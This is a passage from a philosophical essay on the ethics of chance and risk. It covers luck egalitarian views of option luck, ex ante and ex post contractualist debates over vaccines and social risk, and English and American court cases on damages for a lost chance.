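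People who take different risks do differ in a way that may matter. In one of Butt's cases, one person invests in an expedition to recover a sunken ship's cargo and another declines to. If the expedition succeeds, the investor's willingness to take the risk could make it fair for her to be richer. Butt thinks this justification is especially strong because the expedition may add to the total wealth, whereas the coin toss only moves money from one friend to the other. He contrasts this case with one in which two farmers try the same experimental fertiliser, one on carrots and the other on potatoes. The first doubles her yield and the second loses her crop. They took the same kind of gamble, so Butt places them in the same "luck cohort", and the inequality between them looks as unfair as the one between the two friends.

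His principle has an odd consequence when there are three people. Suppose that Ana and Ben each put $100,000 into separate expeditions, with an even chance of doubling their money or losing it all, while Cleo keeps her $100,000. Ana ends up with $200,000 and Ben with nothing. On Butt's principle, the gaps between Cleo and each of the others can be fair, because they took a risk that she declined. But the gap between Ana and Ben is unfair, even though it is the sum of the other two, because they took equal risks and differ only in luck. Nobody could close that gap without changing at least one of the fair ones. This makes the principle difficult to use, though not contradictory.

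### What Stephanie and Fiona could expect

Other luck egalitarians think the exception for option luck was a mistake. Knight (2021), in *An Argument for All-Luck Egalitarianism*, compares two women who become homeless. Stephanie bought blue-chip shares and lost her home when the market collapsed, which had only a 1 percent chance of happening. Fiona covered her house in flammable liquid and set fire to it, with a 99 percent chance of ending up homeless. Both took risks they could have declined, so the standard theory gives neither a claim to help. Knight thinks egalitarians have more reason to help Stephanie.

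He proposes that people should receive the expected value of their choices. Luck is the difference between what someone gets and the expected value of their choice. Suppose each house was worth $300,000 and there were no other gains or losses. Stephanie's choice had an expected cost of $3,000 and Fiona's $297,000. Each lost $300,000, so Stephanie is due $297,000 and Fiona $3,000.

For each of the two friends, the expected result of the bet was

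0.5 × $150,000 + 0.5 × $50,000 = $100,000,

so equality requires that both get back what they started with. Knight admits that this has little intuitive appeal. Richard Arneson had used a very similar bet as an obvious case in which society has no reason to correct the result. Knight replies that the feeling that the winner should keep the money may be right, but that it doesn't come from a concern for equality. People are better off when they can take the risks they want to take, and a society that reversed every gamble would have few entrepreneurs.

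That explains why a government might leave bets alone, but most people would probably tell the loser that he gave his word. If he had won, he would have expected his friend to pay, and now he has to do the same. This reason isn't based on equality or anyone's well-being, and it applies only because he agreed to the bet.

Knight's earlier article *Egalitarian Justice and Expected Value* (2013) considers who should pay the compensation. Winning gamblers can't always cover it, because bad weather might ruin every farmer who took a risk, so the article proposes spreading the cost over the whole community. It also concludes that egalitarian justice favours prohibiting gambling or undoing its effects. In *Leaving Nothing to Chance by Carl Knight*, a 2026 review of Knight's book-length defence of his theory, Duff complains that such a world would be drab and "deprived of a very human kind of hope".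 He mentions a woman who stopped him in London to ask where she could find slot machines for a fun Friday night. Knight can let her play, since he thinks equality is only one value among several, but he would have to say that equality counts against letting her keep a jackpot.

### A gamble nobody would refuse

Knight's best argument uses a different kind of gamble, one that can't turn out worse than the safe option and will probably turn out much better. Lucky and Unlucky can each have 100 units of some benefit for certain, or take a gamble with a 95 percent chance of 200 units and a 5 percent chance of 100. Both take the gamble, and Lucky gets 200 while Unlucky gets 100.

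They could have declined, so this counts as option luck by Dworkin's definition. But his reasons for letting inequalities from option luck stand don't apply here. Neither took a risk that the other avoided, and accepting the gamble doesn't show that they wanted a life with risk in it, because even the most timid person would have accepted it. Knight thinks the inequality isn't even legitimate in Cohen's sense, since he can't see how a choice that no rational person would have declined could make it legitimate.

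Unlucky's complaint is weak in one respect. She ended up with the same 100 that she could have had for certain, so the gamble left her no worse off, and Lucky did nothing to her. She can object only to having less than Lucky, but that is what concerns an egalitarian, and "you chose it" is a poor reply to that objection.

Patients often agree to risks they can't sensibly refuse. Suppose a patient will die without an operation that leaves one patient in twenty disabled. She signs the consent form and is left disabled. Because she signed, the surgeon did not wrong her by operating. But it would be outrageous for the state to refuse her a disability pension on the grounds that she had gambled. Her consent allowed the surgeon to expose her to the risk, but unlike the two friends' bet, it didn't also oblige her to bear the whole loss if things went badly.

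It's hard to say exactly which gambles should count as unrefusable. If the safe option were worth 100.01 instead of 100, Unlucky could do slightly worse by gambling, but no sensible person would decide differently. Some philosophers therefore ask whether the person could reasonably have avoided the risk. Knight objects that wherever they draw this line, someone just on one side will get full compensation and someone just on the other side will get none.

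### Whether the loser wanted the risk

In *When Do Risky Choices Justify Inequality?*, Hyams (2017) avoids this problem by separating a choice from the luck that follows it. Suppose a man walks across a frozen pond, falls through the ice and ends up 50 units worse off. Stepping onto the ice lowered his expected result by 20, because he might fall in, and falling in left him another 30 worse off. Hyams thinks the man should always bear the 20, which came from his choice. On Hyams's view, he is also due compensation for the 30 if he would have preferred a safe alternative with the same expected result, such as a route certain to leave him 20 worse off. Otherwise, he should bear the 30 too.

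Betting had no expected cost for the two friends, since each could expect to have $100,000 whether he bet or not. The loser's entire $50,000 loss was therefore bad luck. But he turned down a safe alternative with the same expected result, which was to keep his money, so by Hyams's test he must bear the loss. Unlucky's gamble had an expected value of 195. If she would have preferred a certain 195 to the gamble, as most people probably would, she doesn't have to accept being worse off than Lucky.

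Equal odds make no difference under this test. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen had proposed that, given certain other conditions, an inequality is justified if people took gambles with the same possible outcomes and the same probabilities. Hyams responds with an example of two people who face identical risks. One prefers that level of risk to any other, while the other would have chosen something safer if he could. Hyams would let luck decide what the first person gets, but not what the second gets. He also thinks that inequality between people who take quite different gambles can be just if they like their gambles equally well.

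The test doesn't require actual consent either. Hyams imagines a man who has no choice but to gamble in a casino, though he loves gambling and would have done so anyway. He thinks luck egalitarians should neither compensate this man for his losses nor take away his winnings. That may be right about what the rest of society owes him. But if somebody forced him to bet, he can surely ask that person for his money back. A thief who takes $50 from a man has robbed him, even if the man was going to bet it on a losing horse.

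It is also hard to find out what somebody would have preferred. Once the result is known, a loser has reason to say he never liked the risk, and a winner to say he loved it. Knight also objects that, on views of this kind, if Unlucky disliked the risk and Lucky enjoyed it, she has a claim to compensation and he has a claim to keep all his winnings, and there may not be enough for both. The friends' bet is simpler because both showed their preference by betting when they could have kept their money.

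Hyams is writing about risks that people choose, but his test can be extended to the kidney patient. She had an even chance of ten more years, or an expected five. If she would rather have had five years for certain, her result is unfair by this test, even though the coin was fair. The doctors did nothing wrong by tossing the coin, because they could not offer her those five years. But unlike the losing friend, she never preferred the gamble to a safe alternative.

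## A vaccine that kills one child in a thousand

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless somebody vaccinates them. The children are too young to accept or refuse a gamble, so whoever picks the vaccine has to gamble for them. Frick asks what could justify that choice to the children it harms.

One vaccine is sure to save every child, but it leaves each of them with one leg permanently paralysed. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, and one child's result has no bearing on another's. If all the children get the second vaccine, the expected number of deaths is

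1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000.

If a million children receive the vaccine, the number who die will probably be close to 1,000. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number is likely to be from 1,000, is √(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 32, so there is roughly a 95 percent probability that between 938 and 1,062 children will die. The probability that they all live is less than one in 10⁴³⁴.

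In Spiekermann's version of the case, the children die of complications, while in Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), the vaccine fails and the virus kills them. In both versions, they would also have died without any vaccine, but the first vaccine would have let them live with a paralysed leg. Rüger notes that losing that life gives them a weaker complaint than losing a healthy one would.

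### What is best for each child

Both sides in the dispute over this case are contractualists. They choose the option that leaves the strongest individual complaint as weak as possible, without adding up the smaller complaints of many people.

Ex ante contractualists such as Frick and Aaron James go by prospects. Frick's main argument begins with a single sick child, who can be called Clara. Rüger illustrates it by putting a healthy life at 10, a life with one paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. The first vaccine is then worth 8 to Clara, and the second is worth

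0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99.

Anyone who cared only about Clara would give her the second vaccine. If another child falls ill, the same reasoning applies to him, and vaccinating him doesn't affect her prospects. Frick repeats this step until there are a million children, and one child's interest never conflicts with another's. The government can tell every child, including those who die, that it did what was best for that child given what it knew.

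The figure of 8 is surely too low, since it would make it sensible to accept almost a 20 percent risk of death to keep a leg, but the argument works for any figure below 9.99. It is also very hard to reject. If Clara's parents had both syringes and chose the second, few people would say they had wronged her. It would be strange for a government to insist on the first because many other children are also ill.

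### The children who die

Ex post contractualists such as Sophia Reibetanz and Rüger reply that some child is practically certain to die, and that this child's complaint will be about dying, not about a one-in-a-thousand risk of dying. Reibetanz holds that if we know a principle will harm someone, that person's complaint should reflect the full harm, even if we can't yet say who it will be. In Rüger's figures, a child who dies gets 0 instead of 8, while a child with a paralysed leg gets 8 instead of 10. Losing 8 is worse than losing 2, and contractualists don't add up the million smaller losses, so ex post contractualists have to choose the first vaccine. T. M. Scanlon, who developed this kind of contractualism, originally took the ex post side but later changed his mind, crediting an early version of Frick's article.

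The best support for the ex post side comes from a third vaccine in Frick's discussion. It is sure to leave 999,000 children in full health and sure to fail the other 1,000, whom doctors have already identified by their genes. Contractualists on both sides prefer the first vaccine to this one, because those 1,000 children are sure to die. But the second vaccine leads to about as many deaths as the third. An ex post contractualist can fairly ask why a dead child's complaint should count for a thousandth as much because nobody could identify her beforehand. Frick answers that knowing that someone will die is different from knowing of a particular person that she will die.

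An opponent could also reject Frick's first step by arguing that even Clara on her own shouldn't get the second vaccine, because the worst outcome deserves extra weight. But compared with the first vaccine, the second gives her a 0.999 probability of gaining 2 and a 0.001 probability of losing 8, so her death would need about 250 times its ordinary weight to reverse the choice.

### Where the two views lead

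The ex post argument would be just as strong if the second vaccine killed only one child. A government would still have to paralyse a million legs to prevent that death, and ordinary life involves such trades all the time. Rüger quotes the legal scholar Barbara Fried, who observes that no real-world conduct is certain beforehand to harm anyone. Even someone who points a gun at a person's head and pulls the trigger may have forgotten to load it. Fried argues that if contractualists let potential victims veto conduct because it carries some risk of serious harm, they will forbid nearly everything people do.

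Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, imagines an illness that would make all forty million Californians limp for two months, and a vaccine against it that kills one person in four million, for an expected ten deaths. An American is more than twenty-two times as likely to be struck by lightning in their lifetime as to die from this vaccine. Most people would allow the vaccine, even though each death is far worse than any one person's limp.

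*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* limits the ex post veto to foreseeable harms, roughly those with at least one expected victim. A single car journey then escapes the veto, but what is permissible depends on how many people one decision covers. In another of Steuwer's cases, every Californian will lose a little finger to polluted groundwater unless the authorities release a chemical that gives each person an independent one in forty million risk of death. Across the state, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one person dies. In Santa Barbara County, with about 450,000 residents, the chance is just over 1 percent. So the ex post view might forbid the state government to release the chemical, because somebody would have a complaint against it, but allow every county to release it, with exactly the same effect on everyone.

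Frick's view has its own bad case, which Rüger supplies. A villain has locked twenty-six hostages in separate glass boxes and makes a bystander choose where he will shoot. One box has thin glass, and a shot at it will kill the hostage inside. The other boxes have thick glass that will stop the bullets, but the debris will disfigure the twenty-five people in them, leaving each at 9.5 instead of 10. If the bystander can see that Zeta is in the thin box, any contractualist will tell him to save her. If the boxes are opaque, however, each hostage has the following prospects:

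- A shot at the thin box is worth 25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62.
- Shots at the thick boxes are worth 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 ≈ 9.52.

An ex ante contractualist therefore has to let the villain kill whoever is in the thin box. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make that right. With twenty hostages instead of twenty-six, the figures would be 9.5 and 9.525, and the bystander would have to save the person in the thin box. So whether one person dies depends on how many others would suffer a much smaller injury, which is the kind of reasoning contractualists set out to avoid. Frick can correctly reply that every hostage, asked from inside an opaque box, would want the villain to shoot at the thin one, but one of them would want it only because she didn't know she was in the thin box.

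Frick admits that his theory goes too far in another case. In his version of the mine example, the money for rescuing a trapped miner could instead reduce the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3 percent to 1 percent. The safety work would save two lives in expectation, but Frick favours the rescue, because the trapped miner faces certain death and so has a stronger claim than anyone else. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save twenty lives in expectation, and here Frick lets the greater loss of life override contractualism. Rüger replies that ex post contractualists can do the same and say that a million paralysed legs are too much harm to accept for saving 1,000 lives. That seems right, and it makes the dispute harder to settle, because each side can appeal to total well-being when its own theory gives an answer it dislikes.

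Public health has a version of this conflict, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's "prevention paradox". Doctors can often save more people by slightly reducing everyone's risk than by concentrating on the few at greatest risk. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that ex ante contractualism fits people's intuitions about many such cases, but doubts that it fits them all. He treats it as a source of important considerations, not a complete ethics of risk.

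In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen looks for a middle position. He thinks the ex ante view gives moral importance to irrelevant information about who people are, and that the ex post view gives the wrong answers about social risk. His "risk-acknowledging" ex post view counts both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they live under. But a child's death and the risk of death she lived under are very different burdens, and any view of this kind needs a way to weigh one against the other.

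### A reason instead of a benefit

In a passage that Spiekermann quotes, Frick concedes that having had some chance of escaping a harm is "typically no better" for someone who actually suffers it. So a child who dies after the second vaccine fares no better than one whom the third vaccine was never going to save.

He can say this and still hold that the risk was justified, because on his view the chance was a reason for choosing the vaccine. Suppose a father drives his injured daughter to hospital by the quickest road, and a tree falls on the car. Her excellent chance of arriving safely did her no good. But if she asks why he took that road, the father can say that it gave her the best chance, which is still true after the accident, without claiming that she benefited from that chance.

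Frick can therefore treat the chance only as a reason to accept the result, without saying that it improved a child's life or satisfied part of her claim. This position is simpler than Broome's because it doesn't treat the chance as a surrogate for satisfying the claim.

The reason doesn't depend on equality, however. Suppose Clara has a condition that raises her risk of death to one in a hundred, ten times that of the other children. The second vaccine is still worth 9.9 to her and the first is worth 8. The government can therefore justify its choice to her in the same words, because it appeals to how good her chance is rather than whether it is fair. In the kidney case, the doctors couldn't do what was best for both patients, so they needed equal odds to show that they had not favoured one over the other. Telling the parents of a dead child that the alternative was worse for her is a better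 answer than telling them that she had the same chance as everyone else.

The reason can also stop applying. Steuwer describes Frick's discussion of a policy of selecting people at random and performing harmful medical experiments on them. If the research saved enough lives, the policy might improve everyone's prospects before the selection. Frick rules it out with what he calls the Decomposition Test, which requires each separate action to be justifiable to each person at the time it is performed. When the researchers begin, they know whom they are about to harm, and they can't justify it to that person by saying that she was unlikely to be selected.

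A lottery for a kidney also has two stages, and the surgeon knows who has lost when he operates on the winner. But the loser's complaint at that point is no stronger than the winner's would be if the loser got the kidney instead. The surgeon may therefore give it to the winner even if we don't count the chance the loser had. The experimental subject has a much stronger complaint, because the researchers are harming her for certain to reduce other people's risks.

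### When the victims are already doomed

Rüger changes the third vaccine slightly. It will still fail exactly 1,000 children because of their genes, and the doctors have tested everyone, but the computer broke down before anybody read the names. As far as anyone knows, each child has the same 1 in 1,000 risk as with the second vaccine. Clara's parents should therefore find the two equally good, and Frick's argument supports this vaccine too. Frick discusses a similar case in which a test could identify the doomed children but would be very expensive. He thinks the government could justify vaccinating everyone without the test.

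Rüger disagrees. He imagines two such vaccines, each of which would fail a different 1,000 children. After the government picks one at random, a technician recovers the names of the children it will fail. Switching to the other vaccine would be pointless and arbitrary, since it would fail a different 1,000 instead. Rüger concludes that the names make no moral difference, so if choosing the vaccine is wrong when the names are known, it is also wrong when they aren't. In practice the list would matter a great deal, because doctors could give those 1,000 children the first vaccine, but the example allows the government to produce only one vaccine.

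Steuwer also thinks that ignorance can make people's interests look more alike than they are. In his example, a doctor has two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric, who have different diseases, and she must give them both the same treatment. She doesn't know which patient has which disease, so every treatment offers them equal prospects. But she knows that whatever helps one will harm the other, and she would be deceiving herself if she thought their interests didn't conflict. The interests of Frick's million children also conflict if their genes already determine who will die, because a guardian who knew all the facts would refuse the vaccine for 1,000 of them.

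Spiekermann sides with the doomed children for a different reason. He changes the harm from death to lifelong disability and severe pain, so that the victims survive to ask why it happened to them. If the cause was random, someone can truthfully tell them that they could easily have escaped. This wouldn't be true if their genes were the cause, because on his account a child with different genes would have been someone else. He doesn't give the victims a veto, and he agrees with Frick that a veto based only on having lost would forbid too much. He claims only that there is a better reason to give the victims of the random vaccine.

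His objection depends on the cause being genetic. As with the university numbers sealed in envelopes, it would not apply if the fatal factor were an infection caught from a door handle last month, even though an infected child would be just as doomed when the doctor arrived.

### Forty million Californians

Michael Otsuka devised two cases that separate doomed victims from unlucky ones. As Steuwer presents them, a comet is bringing a pathogen that will kill millions of people, and the government has two ways to stop it. One will cause a Florida man named Bob Johnson to lose his leg. The other will kill exactly one of forty million Californians. In Dust, a cloud of dust will kill the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition, and nobody knows who that is. In Wheel, a roulette wheel in the sky will drop a ball on one Californian at random.

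Otsuka would sacrifice Bob's leg in both cases. He accepts that the wheel, unlike the dust, distributes objective chances, but thinks this difference should not count for much. Frick's principle, taken on its own, implies that Bob's leg should be spared in both cases. As far as anyone knows, each Californian faces a one in forty million risk, which gives them only a trivial complaint compared with Bob's complaint about the certain loss of his leg.

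Steuwer treats the two cases differently because his objective ex ante view discounts a complaint only by objective risk, not by ignorance of who will be harmed. In Dust, "the Californian with the predisposition" already refers to a particular person, who is certain to die if the government releases the dust. Her complaint therefore counts in full and outweighs Bob's. In Wheel, "the Californian whom the ball will hit" refers to nobody in particular until the wheel has spun. Each of the forty million people has only a tiny complaint, so the government may spin the wheel and save Bob's leg.

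Steuwer imagines the president addressing the victim on television before the government acts. In Dust, the president can apologise to the one person with the predisposition, who may be listening without knowing that the apology is meant for her. In Wheel, there is nobody to apologise to yet. Steuwer thinks contractualists who want to justify an action to each separate person need there to be a particular person they can address.

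He adds two more cases. In Guns, forty million separate guns each have an independent one in forty million chance of firing at a Californian. In Gas, a gas has a one in forty million chance of becoming toxic and killing everyone in the state. In all four cases, the expected number of deaths is one. The last two columns show whether each view, taken alone, lets the government choose the option to spare Bob's leg.

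| | Objective risk to each Californian | Chance that anyone dies | Frick | Steuwer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | Certain death for one, none for the rest | 100% | Yes | No |
| Wheel | 1 in 40 million | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| Guns | 1 in 40 million | 63% | Yes | Yes |
| Gas | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | Yes | Yes |

Steuwer uses Gas against the ex post view. Someone who cares about victims would naturally say that one expected death is equally bad however the risk is spread. But in Gas, even the person who turns out worst off faced only a one in forty million risk of dying. An ex post contractualist can forbid the act only by adding up forty million tiny complaints, which contractualists aren't supposed to do.

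Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, replies that ex post contractualists were wrong to treat equal expected losses alike. Suppose someone must either fire a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded at a person, or destroy a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. The expected loss is the same. Zameska would destroy the box, arguing that people owe justifications only to those who actually exist, and the person facing the gun certainly does. This gives ex post contractualists a way to treat Guns or Gas differently from Wheel. But anyone in the box exists too, and it isn't clear why uncertainty about whether she is there should weaken her claim when uncertainty about who a victim is does not.

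Steuwer's most interesting evidence for his view is a wartime story that Anatol Rapoport told but could not verify. Bomber pilots at a base in the South Pacific had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. Under an alternative plan, half the pilots would fly with more bombs and too little fuel to return, and the other half would not have to fly. This plan was rejected. Steuwer thinks the plan would be no better if all the pilots took off without knowing which planes carried the bombs, even though each man's epistemic risk of death would fall from 75 to 50 percent. Frick's view may support that order, but Steuwer's forbids it because the commanders would be dooming particular men.

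Eyal suggests that people recoil from the plan because the commanders themselves would be killing the pilots. Steuwer answers that he would object just as much if saboteurs had drained the tanks and the commanders declined to call the planes back. But the rejected plan would have saved another twenty-five of every hundred pilots, and a pilot who wanted only to get home should have voted for it. The story shows how strongly people feel about certain death, but it is weaker evidence that this feeling justifies losing another quarter of the pilots.

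Steuwer's view has awkward results in medicine. Suppose a vaccine against a mild illness kills one person in four million. If a random mutation after the injection causes the deaths, he can allow the vaccine. If an undiscovered allergy or gene causes them, then someone was already certain to die if vaccinated, and that person has a complaint of full strength. He accepts that the biological mechanism matters. But some patients' bad reactions surely depend on facts about them that were true before the injection, and in those cases his view is about as strict as the ex post view he rejects.

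A wheel that drops ten balls would kill ten Californians to save one leg. Steuwer thinks this is permissible, although he allows that some larger number of deaths would override the rule. He argues that every Californian would have a duty to call an ambulance for Bob even if there were a one in four million chance that it would skid and kill the caller. Someone who would have had to accept that risk herself can hardly complain that the government accepted it for her. This is a better reason to give a victim's family than a reminder of her excellent odds, because it explains why the odds mattered. They made the risk small enough that she had a duty to take it for Bob.

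### Fifty cents for the loss of an arm

Justifying a risk doesn't settle what should happen to the person it harms. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* considers Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies. While he is ploughing, a piece of an aeroplane falls on him and he loses an arm. In the example, ten million people live under flight paths and get nothing from air travel. Each has a one in a million risk of such an injury over a lifetime, so about ten will suffer one.

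Suppose that $500,000 would fully make up for the loss of an arm. The airlines could pay that sum to each victim, or they could pay everyone under the flight paths a small amount in advance and the victims nothing more. Before any accident, a promise of $500,000 is worth

0.000001 × $500,000 = $0.50

to each person, so an advance payment of fifty cents is just as good for someone who cares only about expected money. A payment of one dollar is better. An ex ante contractualist seems committed to saying that nobody could object to the dollar, and hence that the airlines owe Jeb nothing more when he loses his arm. The article calls this result callous, and it is hard to disagree.

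Other contractualists have tried to avoid it. Rahul Kumar thinks a principle that permits air travel should include both reasonable precautions and a right to compensation. Yunmeng Cai adds that a guarantee of compensation would reduce people's fear. But the fear of a one in a million accident is slight, and the airlines could make up for it by adding a little to the advance payment. They could do the same for most people's preference for insurance over a gamble with the same average value.

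A defender of Frick's approach might answer that these extra payments would cost far too much. The article mentions $10,000 as a sum that a normally cautious person might accept in place of the insurance. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, whereas paying ten victims in full would cost $5 million. The article replies that contractualists should look at each contributor's share, not the total. But even split among a hundred million passengers, the bill would be $1,000 each instead of five cents, which is a real burden. Most people would probably settle for much less, however. If each accepted two dollars, the advance payments would cost every passenger only twenty cents, but Jeb would have only two dollars to compensate him for his arm.

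Kumar also says that people have a general duty to help someone in serious trouble when they can do so with little sacrifice. The article turns this into a dilemma. If the duty only gets Jeb to hospital, he is still left without a livelihood. If it is worth about $500,000 to him, ex post contractualists can appeal to it as well. They can then say that no victim will bear a burden large enough to rule out air travel, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage of allowing ordinary life to go on.

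Frick's Decomposition Test may offer a better reply. Refusing to pay Jeb after the accident is a separate action, and someone would have to justify it to him when his loss is certain and each passenger's share is five cents. Jeb would probably get the money under this test, but he would get it because he needs it, just as he would if lightning had taken his arm. Most people would think he has a further claim because other people put him at risk for their own benefit, and the test leaves this out.

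Compensation also makes the ex post view much less restrictive, because a risky activity can go ahead if its victims end up no worse off than they would have been without it. Money can more or less repair some injuries, but it can't compensate a child who dies after the second vaccine. An ex post contractualist therefore still has to accept the million paralysed legs or let some other consideration override that child's complaint.

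A child who survives with a disability, as in Spiekermann's version, is in a different position from Jeb. The doctors chose the vaccine because it was best for her, whereas planes don't fly over Jeb's field for his sake. Her claim to support may be as urgent as his, but it would be odd for her to demand it from the healthy children, whose own vaccinations did her no harm.

Whichever scheme is right for Jeb, nobody proposes to reduce his $500,000 to account for his 999,999-in-a-million chance of keeping his arm. If that chance were a benefit he still had, he would already have received part of what he was due.

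## Court damages for a lost chance

Jeb lost an arm, but courts have also awarded people damages for a chance that someone else took away. To set the amount, judges have had to decide whether a chance is something a person can lose.

The best-known English case is the Court of Appeal's *Chaplin v. Hicks* (1911). Hicks, an actor and theatrical manager, offered acting jobs to the twelve winners of a newspaper beauty contest, and about 6,000 women sent in photographs. Readers in ten districts voted, the top five in each became finalists, and Hicks was to choose the winners from those fifty. Miss Chaplin came first in her district. But Hicks's secretary sent the invitation to her London address while she was working in Dundee, and it reached her on the day of the appointment. Hicks saw the other forty-nine finalists and gave out all twelve jobs.

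A jury found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to give her an opportunity to appear, and awarded her £100. His lawyer argued that she should get a token sum, perhaps a shilling, because nobody could say whether she would have won. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Justice Vaughan Williams put the average finalist's chance at about one in four, and said a jury might well think a finalist's place would have fetched a good price if its owner could have sold it.

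The jobs lasted three years. Four of them paid £5 a week, four paid £4 and four paid £3, so the average job paid about £624 in all. A chance of 12 in 50 was therefore worth

0.24 × £624 ≈ £150

in wages. But she would have had to work for those wages, and without the job she was free to work elsewhere. *Chaplin v Hicks* (2021), a blog post about the case, makes this point and reports that the economist John Maynard Keynes thought £100 too high on averages alone. It would have been about right if winning had left her £417 better off than losing.

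Suppose, though, that Hicks had secretly picked his twelve from the photographs and held the interviews for show. Missing the interview would then have lost the plaintiff a job if she was on his list and made no difference if she wasn't. Damages worth a quarter of a job would be wrong in either case. Courts have faced this problem in medical cases, where the patient's condition may have determined the outcome before the doctor made a mistake.

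### A coin that had already landed

In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority*, which reached the House of Lords in 1987, a schoolboy had fallen twelve feet from a tree and fractured his hip. The hospital missed the fracture and sent him home. An X-ray revealed it five days later, but he was left with a permanent disability. The medical evidence indicated a 75 percent chance that he would have developed the disability even with prompt treatment. The trial judge awarded him £11,500, a quarter of the damages for the full disability.

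The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, overturned the £11,500 award. Whether the fall had left enough blood vessels intact to save the joint was already settled when the boy reached the hospital, and it probably hadn't. English courts decide such questions about the past on the balance of probabilities, so they treat whatever is more likely than not as certain. In law, therefore, the boy had no chance left when he arrived. Baroness Hale later explained that the coin had already come down by then. The trial judge had awarded damages for an epistemic probability, like that of a coin under a cup, but the Lords required a chance that was still open.

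The House of Lords returned to the question of damages for a lost chance in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005). In 1994 Malcolm Gregg showed his doctor a lump under his arm, and the doctor told him it was harmless fatty tissue. It was cancer, and the mistake delayed his treatment by nine months. Most of the judges worked from the finding that the delay had cut his chance of surviving ten years free of the disease from 42 percent to 25 percent. Because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment, he lost his case by three votes to two.

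Lord Nicholls, one of the two dissenters, called the rule irrational because it allows damages to a patient whose chance of recovery falls from 60 to 40 percent but not to one whose chance falls from 40 percent to nothing. He thought this made the doctor's duty meaningless for patients with poor prospects. He also distinguished Gregg from the boy in the tree, because doctors could not have established any fact about Gregg in 1994 that would have shown whether prompt treatment would work. Baroness Hale compared some cases to a coin that the doctor snatches from the air, since the outcome is still undecided when the doctor is negligent.

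Lord Hoffmann denied that chance had decided Gregg's outcome. He held that Gregg's disease had a determinate cause, perhaps in his genes, and that when causes are unknown, the law requires the claimant to prove his case. He made an exception for human choices, which the law treats as free, and thought this might partly explain why people can recover damages for chances that depend on someone else's decision, as Miss Chaplin's did. Stevens (2005) replied in *Gregg v Scott*, an email to fellow lawyers on the day of the ruling, by citing a Victorian judge's remark that a man's state of mind is as much a fact as the state of his digestion.

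Hoffmann's argument would also imply that a lottery ticket is worthless before the draw, since a lottery machine follows the laws of physics as strictly as a tumour does. Nobody thinks that, and Hoffmann himself compared the chances that courts do pay for to lottery tickets. Ignorance of the result is enough to give a ticket a price. If chances of survival are different, it must be for some other reason.

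Baroness Hale, who voted with him, gave two reasons against paying for lost chances. The first, borrowed from the legal scholar Tony Weir, was that a chance of keeping a leg is a different kind of thing from a leg, whereas a chance of money is just less money. (Henning said much the same about the kidney patient, who cannot be "half saved".) The second was practical. Suppose a leg is worth £100,000. Under the existing rule, a patient who had a 90 percent chance of keeping it gets the full £100,000, and one who had a 20 percent chance gets nothing. If courts paid for chances, the first would get £90,000 and the second £20,000. Most successful claimants would therefore get less than they do now, unless they could choose whichever rule suited them, in which case doctors would nearly always have to pay something.

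The English position stayed the same after the case. In *Wright v Cambridge Medical Group* (2011), the Court of Appeal said that any extension of lost-chance claims to medical negligence was a matter for the Supreme Court, which had replaced the House of Lords. The High Court of Australia rejected a similar claim in *Tabet v Gett* (2010).

### The price of Mr Matsuyama's chance

Many American states have gone the other way. The leading case in Massachusetts is *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum*, which the state's Supreme Judicial Court decided in 2008. Kimiyoshi Matsuyama first saw Dr Birnbaum in 1995, with heartburn and a history of stomach trouble. Birnbaum knew that Matsuyama had a raised risk of stomach cancer but didn't order the tests that could have found it until May 1999. Matsuyama died that October, leaving a wife and a young son.

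The jury decided that he had a 37.5 percent chance of survival when the negligence began. It valued the full loss from his death at $875,000 and awarded his family

0.375 × $875,000 = $328,125.

The court upheld the award. It reasoned that a patient's probability of survival is part of his condition, so a doctor who reduces it has injured him. The family still had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the doctor had reduced Matsuyama's chance of survival, but they didn't have to prove that he would probably have lived.

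For future cases the court told juries to subtract the chance that remained after the negligence from the chance before it, and multiply the difference by the full loss. In its example, a death is worth $600,000 in damages and the doctor's mistake lowers the patient's chance from 45 to 15 percent:

(0.45 − 0.15) × $600,000 = $180,000.

The jury in Matsuyama's case didn't subtract the chance he still had after the negligence. If that chance was 5 percent, the highest figure in evidence, his family should have received $284,375. The court let the larger award stand because the defendants hadn't properly raised the objection at trial.

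The court's formula gives the chance no value of its own, although the court described the chance as something of great value. If the full loss had been $200,000, the same thirty percentage points would have been worth $60,000. If the outcome had been worth nothing, the chance would have been worth nothing too, as chance instrumentalism implies. Under this formula, Bob, who wanted a chance of a watch he had no use for, would receive no damages.

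A companion case, *Renzi v. Paredes*, also counts against treating the chance as a separate good. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2008) extended the new rule to a patient whose chance had fallen from better than even to less than even. But it held that a jury may make a doctor pay for a patient's death or for her lost chance of survival, not both, as Medical Economics reported. Someone whose car and bicycle are both destroyed can claim for both. If a chance of living were likewise a possession separate from life, the family of a patient who would probably have survived with proper care could claim for both the chance and the life. Barring the double claim makes sense if the chance is a stand-in for the life.

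### The patients who recover

If reducing a patient's chance of recovery is itself an injury, then a doctor who reduces it injures her even if she recovers. Yet courts generally don't award damages for the lost chance once she has recovered. She may get damages for extra pain or treatment, but those are separate losses.

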